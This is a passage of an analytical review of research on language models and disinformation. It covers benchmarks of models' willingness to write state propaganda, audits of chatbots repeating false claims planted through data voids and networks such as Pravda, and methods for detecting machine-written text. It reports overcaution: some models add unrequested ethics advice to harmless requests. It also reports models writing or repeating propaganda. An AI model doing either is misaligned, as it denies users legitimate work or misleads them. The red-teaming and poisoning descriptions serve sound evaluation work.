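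The two main models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, complied least often when requests were in English and when the claims were about the United States. Llama complied with 68% of the English requests about American claims, but with more than 97% of the requests in Nepali, whatever region the claims were about. For claims about Cameroon, GPT-4o complied with 77% of requests in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu. Since the claims were the same in each language, the language itself must have made the difference. A lack of training text does not fully explain this difference, because GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo than in several languages with much more text online.

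The comparison between regions is less reliable because each region had its own claims, and the American ones may have been easier to recognise as hoaxes. In English, Llama's rate for Nigerian claims was 69%, almost the same as for American ones.

Khan and colleagues dealt with this by turning the requests into templates, in which software replaced the name of the country, politician, city or religious group with an equivalent from each of 195 countries. Llama 3.3 wrote 669,280 replies, far too many for people to read, and the same model judged them. For requests in English, its compliance rate was 83.3% for Eswatini, 82.1% for São Tomé and Príncipe and 82.0% for Yemen, but 65.6% for the United States and 65.2% for Australia.

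These rates tend to fall as a country's Human Development Index rises. The index is a United Nations score from 0 to 1 that combines income, education and life expectancy. Khan and colleagues used it as a rough proxy for how much a country appears in the training data. The correlation in English was −0.35, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. It was strongest in French (−0.42), weaker but statistically significant in Turkish, Arabic and Igbo, and not significant in Nepali, Farsi or Urdu.

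With 195 countries, even a modest correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect is small. A correlation of −0.35 means the index accounts for about an eighth of the variation between countries. The fitted line for English predicts a difference of less than four percentage points between a country scoring 0.5 and one scoring 0.95. The type of target mattered much more. In English, Llama complied with 88% of requests about religious groups and 77% about countries, but only 41% about public figures. Its developers may have trained it mainly to avoid defaming people. It may also recognise an American celebrity more readily than one from Eswatini, which could explain part of the gap between countries.

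### Models released in 2026

The main models in both of these studies date from 2024. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested 17 newer models in July 2026. Their system monitors about a million items a week from media and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, extracts claims that would do harm if widely believed, and samples 50 of them. Because the claims change every week, developers cannot train a model to recognise the test. The researchers ask each model to write a social media post promoting each claim, and they word the request in four ways. None of the requests mentions the claim's source or whether it is true.

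The judge records whether the model refused and, if it didn't, whether the post "amplified" the claim by adding harmful details, "preserved" it, or "attenuated" it by removing most of the harm. Only amplified and preserved posts count as compliance. As a control, Quelle and colleagues requested posts about 50 harmless political facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO. The results below cover nine of the models.

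| Model | Produced a post | Complied with state-linked claims | Complied with harmless claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.1% | 9.0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.1% | 10.0% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.8% | 13.2% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.8% | 25.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 44.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7% | 63.8% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.0% | 66.5% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.7% | 66.6% | 96% |
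| Ministral 14B | 99.9% | 90.7% | 96% |

A low rate is achievable, but most developers have not achieved it. Size does not explain the differences. Mistral's three small Ministral models all complied with about nine requests in ten, and made the claim worse than the original in more than 60% of all their replies. Newer models are not always more cautious. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of requests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

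Some of this caution also affected the harmless control requests. The Claude models fully complied with less than three quarters of them. Haiku, for instance, tended to add unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge marked as attenuation. Another control used 50 well-documented claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18% of these requests, compared with 96% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 complied with 24%, partly because its provider, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 requests before they reached the model. A refusal may therefore come from political censorship, and anyone looking only at the compliance rate would mistake it for safety.

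InfoOps Bench measures how willing models are to promote a state's message, which may not be strictly false. Quelle and colleagues exclude claims that their fact-checking model labels true, but they keep misleading and unverifiable ones, and some propaganda consists of predictions that nobody can yet show to be false.

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) reports a smaller test for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, with a similarly wide range of misinformation rates: 5.75% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 17% for GPT-5, 71.25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.25% for DeepSeek-R1. Enkrypt AI, which sells security tools for AI systems, contributed to the work. The highest rate, 80%, came from an open-weight model whose safety training had been deliberately removed. That was only about six points above DeepSeek-R1, whose safety training was intact, whereas the two models differed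 by 44 points in the report's separate category of harmful content.

Claude models' low compliance rates do not hold for every kind of request. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a simulation in which one model writes a post containing a fabricated claim and other models encounter it. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to write the post in 13 of 540 cases and Claude Opus 5 in three, so they wrote it about 98% and 99% of the time, compared with compliance rates of 10% and 13% in InfoOps Bench. The other eight models never refused. Two likely reasons for the difference are that a newly invented claim does not resemble propaganda the models have learned to recognise, and that this study counted only explicit refusals.

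### What counts as compliance

A model's compliance rate can depend heavily on the marking rule. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post in response to every request in InfoOps Bench, so a rule that counted every post as compliance would have given it a rate of 100%. Under the rule that Quelle and colleagues used, the rate was 44.5%, because most of the posts removed, weakened or rejected the claim.

A similar problem arises with articles that rebut the claim. A model asked for a news story claiming that a massacre was staged may write a competent one explaining that it was real. Vykopal and colleagues handled such cases by rating each text on several questions. They called a text dangerous if it was a well-formed news article that supported the narrative with new arguments, and safe if it argued against the narrative or contained a refusal or disclaimer. Everything else was neutral. The GlobalLies markers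 chose only between complied and refused. This is quicker and gives high agreement, but it is less informative about how useful the article would be to a propagandist.

A reply with a disclaimer falls between refusal and compliance. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, separately counts refusals, replies with substantial disclaimers, and clean compliance. Claude attached such disclaimers to about a quarter of its outputs, while the other three models rarely did. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which covers harmful requests of all kinds, also separates full compliance (17%) from partial compliance (4%). Reporting the categories separately seems better than choosing one rule for how to count disclaimers, because a disclaimer may well help a student who reads to the end but does little to stop a propagandist, who can delete it.

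It is harder to say what a model should do with a claim it cannot check. One GlobalLies template concerns two cases of Marburg virus in a named country. This is false for most countries on most days, but newspapers do report such cases, and a model without internet access cannot check the day's events. Khan and colleagues checked 50 filled-in requests and found two that someone could interpret as true. The claims were therefore nearly all false, but the model may not have been able to identify many of them as false. Compliance in such cases shows that the model will write news from an unverified tip, which a journalist might want it to do.

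Some requests in these tests may not be harmful at all. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten requests that an earlier study had presented as violating OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were fine. A high compliance rate on such a list is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

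### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The rates must be estimates of the same kind of quantity, and each must measure it accurately. This sounds obvious, but published comparisons often fail the first condition by allowing different numbers of tries. In one case that they re-examined, a method with a success rate of 89% appeared to beat a rival with 31%. The winner had effectively succeeded if any one of 392 responses was harmful, while the loser had a single response per request. If a request succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent tries is

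$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 1% and $K$ at 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%. The effect is smaller but still large with only a few tries. If NewsGuard had allowed up to five tries for every narrative, and each try had an equal chance of success, a rate of 28% per try would have produced its 80%. Only some narratives needed repeated attempts, so the true single-try rate was probably much higher. Even so, the 80% is not comparable to a rate from a test that allows one try per request.

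The mix of requests matters just as much. Khan and colleagues cite an audit by Hussain and colleagues (2025) in which language models complied with 86% of 109 requests for health misinformation. The audit studied jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusal training, so its figure is weak evidence of how a model responds to a plain request for a vaccine hoax. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Cuevas and colleagues, who found that refusals most often concerned public health.

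The second condition, accuracy, often depends on the judge. Vykopal and colleagues found that GPT-4 saw disclaimers in 52 of Falcon's texts where human readers saw 11. Let $\alpha$ be the true compliance rate, and let $t$ and $f$ be the judge's true and false positive rates, with compliant replies as the items sought. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate $m$ will on average be

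$$m = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

In GlobalLies the judge agreed with human markers 89.9% of the time. Suppose that it errs 10% of the time in each direction, so that $t$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.1. Rearranging the formula then gives

$$\alpha = \frac{m-0.1}{0.8}$$

The measured rate of 83.3% for Eswatini implies a true rate of about 91.6%, and the measured rate of 65.6% for the United States implies about 69.5%. The gap between the two countries grows from 17.7 points to about 22. Such errors pull every rate towards 50%, so they make high rates look lower and differences look smaller.

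The Nepali results show some sign of this. Human markers found that Llama complied with more than 97% of the Nepali requests for every region, while in the larger, machine-marked experiment no country's rate in Nepali exceeded 87.3%. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time would record a 97% rate as about 88%. But the requests in the two experiments were not identical, so the judge's errors may not explain all of the difference.

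An overall accuracy of 90% does not establish the assumption that the judge errs equally in both directions. If two countries both have a true rate of 80%, and the judge's mistakes are all missed compliance in one and all false alarms in the other, a judge with 90% accuracy in both would give measured rates of 70% for the first and 90% for the second. That would be enough to create the whole gap between Eswatini and the United States. It isn't very likely, since the articles for both countries were in English and came from the same templates, but the published accuracy does not rule it out. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model it marks, and the same could be done for languages and countries.

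The assumption fails in InfoOps Bench, whose judge agreed with human markers 92.3% of the time. If the judge wrongly marked 7.7% of refusals as compliance, even a model that refused everything would score about 7.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 3%, so the formula would give it a negative compliance rate. The judge must therefore be more accurate on plain refusals than it is overall, and it probably makes most of its mistakes on posts that soften a claim without removing it.

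## When chatbots repeat falsehoods they were not asked to invent

Compliance tests imitate a user who wants false content, but most people who ask a chatbot about the news presumably want the truth. About 10% of Americans now ask chatbots about the news at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026). The risk for people who want the truth is that the chatbot will repeat a falsehood someone else has published. Red teams use the repetition rate to measure how often this happens.

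### From a question to a false answer

Pro-China outlets have claimed that eight million Taiwanese signed an online petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. Suppose a user asks a chatbot in Mandarin whether this is true. The story is newer than the model's training data, so the chatbot searches the web. The search engine returns the pages that best match the question, and most of them come from outlets promoting the story, because newspapers seldom report that a petition did not happen. Software adds text from these pages to the user's question and passes everything to the model, which generates a probable continuation. When the text contains several reports that agree with each other, the continuation is likely to be a summary of them.

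In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) describe how NewsGuard put this question to 11 chatbots. Vibe, from the French company Mistral, replied in Mandarin that millions had signed the petition, "according to multiple media reports", and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that a French government agency has traced to employees of Chinese state media. In English, Vibe answered that there was no credible evidence of it.

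Researchers call a subject a data void when few reliable pages cover it and a search therefore returns mostly unreliable ones. Many voids open when a rumour starts and close when journalists or fact-checkers write about it, so the date of a test can change its result.

Chatbots also repeat falsehoods from reputable sites. In June 2025, social media users claimed that flight data showed a Chinese military cargo plane secretly entering Iran. Talbot and Olson (2025) report in *AI False Claims Monitor* that six of 11 chatbots stated this as fact six days after the claim first appeared. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had both run the story, so a chatbot that ignored every disreputable website would still have found it. NewsGuard disproved the claim by checking the flight histories and writing to the flight-tracking company, which chatbots do not normally do before answering.

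### The Pravda network

Russia's Pravda network publishes enough to fill many data voids. It consists of about 150 websites aimed at 49 countries and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024 and NewsGuard's count of 207 provably false claims. Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one Pravda site gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

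NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, concluded that the network's pages are meant for software rather than human readers. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Critics call this "LLM grooming". The pages could affect a chatbot's answers if developers collect them as training text or if the chatbot retrieves them in a search.

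In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's claims about a third of the time. It had tested them on 15 false stories that the network spread between April 2022 and February 2025. Two months later, NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a lower failure rate of 24% in another audit of Pravda claims, even though this figure also counted non-responses.

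Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute the first result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, used obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025, they ran their own test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 questions. Five were NewsGuard's, three concerned famous claims such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for 416 answers in total.

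Of the answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Most of the answers that linked to Pravda cast doubt on the claim, and four used a Pravda page to support it. No answers to the questions about famous claims linked to Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues infer that data voids explain the links better than grooming does, because successful grooming should affect answers on all kinds of subjects.

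That is good evidence against the idea that Pravda has changed what chatbots say about the war in general. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the network's operators exploit data voids, because the voids would produce the same pattern whether or not the operators were targeting them. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that an operation aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, while Pravda translates everything. Still, a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them.

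Their figures also suggest that both sides may be paying too much attention to Pravda. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to a Pravda site. Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 links. Most of the falsehoods must therefore have come from other pages, the training data or invention by the model. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely to be the main cause, because different chatbots failed on the same questions, but they did not test for it.

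NewsGuard replies to critics in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that some real users do have an agenda, and that later tests give different results because reliable reporting has since appeared. The timing argument is reasonable for its regular audits, which use claims from the same month, but weak for the Pravda test, which included stories up to three years old.

The disagreement affects what developers should do. If the problem is Pravda, they can block its 150 websites. But DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Pravda pages cited on Wikipedia, and Lawfare reports that another Russian operation, Storm-1516, passes its stories through so many outlets that they end up in ordinary search results. Blocking the original sites would not remove those copies. Filling the voids with reliable reporting would help no matter who had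 planted the false pages, and even if nobody had.

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard has also tested chatbots since July 2024, monthly at first and quarterly by 2026. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, each audit uses ten false claims that are spreading online. Analysts put each claim to every chatbot three times, as a neutral question, a leading question and a malign request, for a total of 30 answers per chatbot. Each answer counts as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. Answers that repeat the claim with only a note of caution count as misinformation.

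The third of NewsGuard's audit that uses malign requests measures something closer to compliance than to repetition. NewsGuard includes all non-responses in its combined failure rate. A non-response to a sincere question is unhelpful, but it may be exactly what the developer wanted for a malign request.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
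| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate for January 2026 was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard ran the audit again in May 2026, but its public summary does not include the rate.

NewsGuard (2025) reported in September 2025 that the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims had almost doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. Its combined failure rate, which also counts non-answers, fell from 49% to 35% over the same period because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. They gave more false answers and more correct ones. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. That is a real deterioration, though much less than a doubling, and some of it may come from difficult questions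 that the chatbots would previously have declined.

The repetition rate seems to be the better measure of harm, and the share of debunks the better measure of usefulness. A user who asks about a rumour and gets no answer is no worse informed than before and can look elsewhere, but one who gets a confident false answer may stop looking.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the increase to web search, which made chatbots more likely to answer and exposed them to unreliable pages. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) gives a similar explanation, but adds that the same changes made chatbots more accurate on some questions. The explanation is plausible, but the audits did not compare the same chatbots with and without search. Search probably helps when good pages on a topic exist, and does harm when there are few or none (a data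 void).

### How much 30 answers can show

With only 30 answers per chatbot, chance has a large effect. In August 2025, ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot each repeated falsehoods in 40% of their answers, as Dataconomy reported, which means 12 out of 30. If each answer has the same independent chance of being false, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for that chance:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

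Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of answers and $z$ is 1.96. With $\hat p = 0.4$ and $n = 30$, the interval runs from roughly 25% to 58%. According to The Decoder, Claude had the lowest rate, 10%, and Gemini had the next lowest, 16.67%. These rates correspond to three and five false answers. Claude's interval runs from about 3% to 26%, so the audit gives fairly good evidence that Claude did better than ChatGPT that month, but almost none that Claude did better than Gemini.

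The true uncertainty is larger because the answers are not independent. They concern only ten claims, and a chatbot that repeats a claim when asked about it neutrally will probably also repeat it when the question assumes it is true. Adding more chatbots doesn't solve this. The August 2025 average covered 300 answers, 30 for each claim, so one widely repeated hoax could raise the average by as much as ten percentage points.

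This probably explains much of the monthly variation. The average fell from 28% in June 2025 to 20% in July, then rose to 35% in August. The chatbots are unlikely to have improved and then deteriorated that quickly, but NewsGuard tested different claims each time. The year-on-year change also depends heavily on the month chosen. The repetition rate almost doubled between August 2024 and August 2025, but fell by a third between July 2024 and July 2025.

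NewsGuard has a commercial reason to prefer the larger figure. It has launched its own chatbot, which it promotes by saying, after more than a year of monthly reviews, that existing models spread false claims "on average 35% of the time". The 35% is the average across chatbots for August 2025 alone, and the rate was lower in every other month in the table.

### More favourable results

In mid-July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots with web access and four search engines on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They used a neutral question and a leading one about each story. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six, for instance, rejected a question that assumed Ukraine had bombed a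 historic monastery, when Russia had shelled it.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots left the falsehood completely unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). The search engines did worse even though the test was arguably easier for them, since a page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that some search engines place above their links did worse than the links. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories for which they appeared.

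Much of the difference between this 7% rate and NewsGuard's usual, far worse results comes from scoring. NPR called an answer a complete failure only if it began wrongly, never analysed the claim accurately and reached the wrong conclusion. Answers that got some of this right counted as "muddled". Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Under NewsGuard's rule, that answer would count as misinformation because it repeats the claim with only a caution.

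If the muddled answers count as failures, the chatbots' failure rate in the NPR test rises to about a quarter. That is close to the 24% that Lin and Blachez found in English that month, also using only neutral and leading questions. The tests covered different claims and chatbots, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that their results are broadly consistent about how chatbots behave.

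Models did even better when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, audited their answers about American elections. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026, covering ten states in English and Spanish. For each state they wrote five leading questions based on false or disputed claims about subjects such as voting machines and non-citizens voting. In English, the models gave 300 answers to these questions, refuting the claim in 91% of them and affirming it in four. ISD notes that other researchers have found similar results, and links to tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

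The choice of claims probably explains most of the gap between this 1% and NewsGuard's figures. American journalists have spent years debunking stories about stolen elections, while NewsGuard deliberately picks claims that are only starting to spread. The models did worse on vaguer or less familiar claims, and five of the six failed to refute one about ballot harvesting in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore call their results a best case. The models tested also differed, as NewsGuard's list for July 2026 includes Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, whereas ISD had tested Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash a month earlier.

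ISD also asked 15 ordinary questions per state about how to vote. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong. All six models, in at least one language, said that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot solely because of a missing or incorrect date, which a court had ruled out in 2025. One model gave the wrong date for the election. Old laws and old official pages were enough to produce these errors, without anyone planting false information. An American voter in 2026 was apparently more likely to get a false answer to an innocent question about procedure than to a loaded question about fraud.

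Some audits count how often chatbots cite unreliable sources rather than how often they repeat false claims, which produces much higher rates. In September 2026, NewsGuard examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots and found that 48.2% cited a partisan website made to look like local news, and that only one answer identified such a site as partisan (Novaknown, *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites*, 2026). Siskind's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that major AI platforms cited propaganda aligned with America's adversaries in most answers about international conflicts. A citation may give a site undeserved readers and respectability, but a chatbot can cite a site without repeating its falsehoods. Most of the answers that cited Pravda in Alyukov and colleagues' test did not endorse its claims.

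### Differences between languages

A subject can be a data void in one language and well covered in another. In their July 2026 audit, Lin and Blachez asked 11 chatbots about the same ten pro-China falsehoods in English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the claims in response to neutral and leading questions 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot tested, had the highest combined rate, at 30% in English and 50% in Mandarin. But three of the 11, including ChatGPT and Gemini, repeated the claims more often in English than in Mandarin.

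The subject mattered more than the language. The chatbots repeated claims about Taiwan 35% of the time and claims about the West 20% of the time. In English alone, the rates were 33% and 15%. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media cover Taiwan's local news so little that much of what a search finds comes from Chinese state media. There were only five claims about each subject, so some of the gap could come from the particular stories.

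Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Misinformation Monitor* that an earlier NewsGuard audit in seven languages found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. Those figures include non-responses, so they are not comparable with the 33% for Mandarin.

ISD's results for Spanish show that chatbots can perform worse in one language than another even when propaganda isn't involved. The models refuted false election claims almost as often in Spanish (89%) as in English (91%). But on ordinary voting questions, only 55% of Spanish answers were complete and accurate, compared with 71% in English. Most of the additional failures were omissions, such as a missing deadline. One in six Spanish answers to the leading questions also had no links to sources, compared with about 3% in English.

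### What a fact-check changes

If data voids cause chatbots to repeat falsehoods, publishing a fact-check should reduce the repetition. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues, examined this using 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers, repeated it in 3% and left the matter unclear in 16%. They rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% of the others.

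These percentages also imply that fact-checkers had covered only about three in ten of the stories. The comparison does not prove that the fact-checks caused the difference, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other journalists are also more likely to have covered. Wack and colleagues have some further evidence from an analysis they describe as exploratory, in which models echoed the specific vocabulary of published corrections when those corrections had appeared in time to enter the models' training data.

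Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested this more directly. From February 2026, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about a claim shortly before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. In five months the reporters found 39 major errors. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the trial gives no repetition rate. Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used developer access rather than the products most people use, and Google added that the Gemini models tested were out of date.

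The comparison before and after publication is still useful because the claim and the question stayed the same. Every model that had accepted a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window corrected its answer once the fact-check was online. For a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model changed their answers and cited Full Fact, but two other Gemini models did not. Grok also stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its new answer wrongly said he was not the mayor.

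## Telling machine-written text from human text

Red teams know which texts a machine wrote because they had them generated, but an editor or moderator who comes across a suspicious article usually has only the text to judge from. Untrained readers are bad at telling machine-written text from human text, as Spitale and colleagues found with tweets. Software has an advantage because it can use the probabilities that language models assign to words. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Others are classifiers that learn to separate the two kinds of text from labelled examples.

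### Measuring predictability

A language model can score a finished text as well as write one. The software feeds it the text one token at a time and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model mostly picks tokens with a high probability when it writes, so its own output scores well. People choose improbable words more often. The usual measure is log-perplexity, the average improbability of a text's $n$ tokens:

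$$\log \text{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The simplest detector flags a text as machine-written if its predictability exceeds some threshold. It therefore wrongly flags predictable human writing, such as a routine weather report.

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model wrote a passage by making several small changes to the wording and checking whether they consistently lower the passage's probability under the model. Because a model chooses likely words, its text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, where almost any small edit makes it less probable. Human text is usually not at such a peak, so an edit may raise or lower its probability.

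*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) summarises the procedure as perturb, score and compare. A second language model blanks out random two-word stretches of the passage $x$, until 15% of the words are gone, and fills the gaps with words of its own. It does this 100 times. The model suspected of writing the passage then scores the original and all the altered versions $\tilde{x}$, and the detector computes the difference:

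$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\log p(\tilde{x})\big]$$

The second term is the average log-probability of the altered versions. For human text, $d$ is close to zero, and for the model's own text it is usually large and positive. Mitchell and colleagues show that $d$ approximates the curvature of the log-probability around the passage, meaning how sharply it falls in all directions.

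Researchers often compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the detection threshold changes. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written text higher than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

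To test DetectGPT, Mitchell and colleagues gave language models the first 30 tokens of real news reports and had them write the rest. They call the results "fake news articles", but the test concerned only whether a machine wrote them, not whether they were false. For GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind. On Wikipedia paragraphs, its AUROC for the same model was 0.79. DetectGPT works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, but someone checking a text seldom knows which model that was, and ChatGPT did not supply its probabilities.

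Another difficulty is the prompt, which the detector never sees. The standard example, which *VietBinoculars* (2025) repeats, is a request for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Capybaras and astrophysics seldom occur together, so the reply has a high log-perplexity even though a machine wrote it in its usual manner. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) corrects for this by using two closely related models. At each position $i$, the first model gives every possible token $v$ a probability $p_i(v)$, and the second gives it $q_i(v)$. The cross-perplexity measures how improbable the first model's predictions are according to the second:

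$$\log \text{XPPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v} p_i(v)\,\log q_i(v), \qquad B(x) = \frac{\log \text{PPL}(x)}{\log \text{XPPL}(x)}$$

The second model also supplies the log-perplexity, which is the numerator of the ratio $B$. The denominator, the log cross-perplexity, estimates how improbable a machine's words would be in that context. Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine-written capybara story has a log-perplexity of 3 and a log cross-perplexity of 4, so $B$ is 0.75. A person's weather report might have 2 for both, so $B$ is 1. Lower values suggest machine text, so a detector using log-perplexity alone would pick the weather report, while one using the ratio would pick the capybara story.

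Binoculars classifies a text as machine-written if its score $B$ falls below a threshold. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) computes $B$ with two versions of the Falcon model and describes setting the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate. Unlike DetectGPT, Binoculars can recognise text from models unrelated to the two used to compute the score.

### Learning from examples

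To train a classifier, developers gather a large collection of texts whose authorship they know and adjust a neural network until it gives high scores to the machine-written texts and low scores to the human ones. They do not have to specify in advance how the two differ. But the network may learn peculiarities of the collection, such as its topics or the style of one model, and fail on other texts.

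Commercial detectors use both trained classifiers and perplexity. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, Pangram is a trained classifier that does not use perplexity. Its makers say they reduce false positives by "hard-negative mining", which is further training on the human texts that it most easily mistakes for machine-written ones. Originality.ai is also a trained classifier. GPTZero relies on perplexity and on "burstiness", which is how much predictability varies within a text and tends to be higher in human writing.

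### Detectors on false news articles

Vykopal and colleagues ran 13 detectors on the 1,200 articles from their compliance test and on 73 human-written fake news articles. The human articles came from fact-checking platforms and from sites that promote conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. Both groups covered the same hoaxes, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising the subject.

The best detector, a classifier that other researchers had trained on news written by humans and by ChatGPT, had an AUROC of 0.97. GPTZero reached 0.89, ZeroGPT 0.81, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector 0.68 and Grover's detector 0.59. Vykopal and colleagues also report macro F1, which combines the share of each kind of article that a detector finds with how often its labels are right, averaged over the two kinds. On this measure the best detector scored 0.82 and GPTZero 0.64.

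The gap between 0.97 and 0.82 arises largely because machine-written articles far outnumbered human ones. The best detector's published averages imply that it caught about 95% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 9% of the human ones. But the 5% it missed came to 60 of the 1,200 machine-written articles, nearly as many as the total number of human articles. So when this detector labelled an article human, it was right only about half the time.

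These figures are also optimistic, because Vykopal and colleagues chose each detector's threshold on the same articles they used to test it. They describe the results as a theoretical maximum. Several ready-made detectors needed thresholds close to 0 or 1 and would have done worse at a more ordinary setting. The researchers also did not try to disguise any of the texts.

The best detector separated articles by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Mistral almost perfectly from human ones, with AUROCs of 0.99 or more. It did worst on OPT-IML-Max (0.84), which Vykopal and colleagues considered the weakest writer of the ten models. A model can evidently write well and still be easy to recognise. OpenAI's old detector, by contrast, had an AUROC of 0.93 for articles by Babbage, a small early version of GPT-3, but only 0.17 for ChatGPT's. That is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and means that the detector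 usually rated ChatGPT's articles as more human than those by people.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In early 2023, OpenAI launched a classifier to detect machine-written text. By OpenAI's figures, it caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

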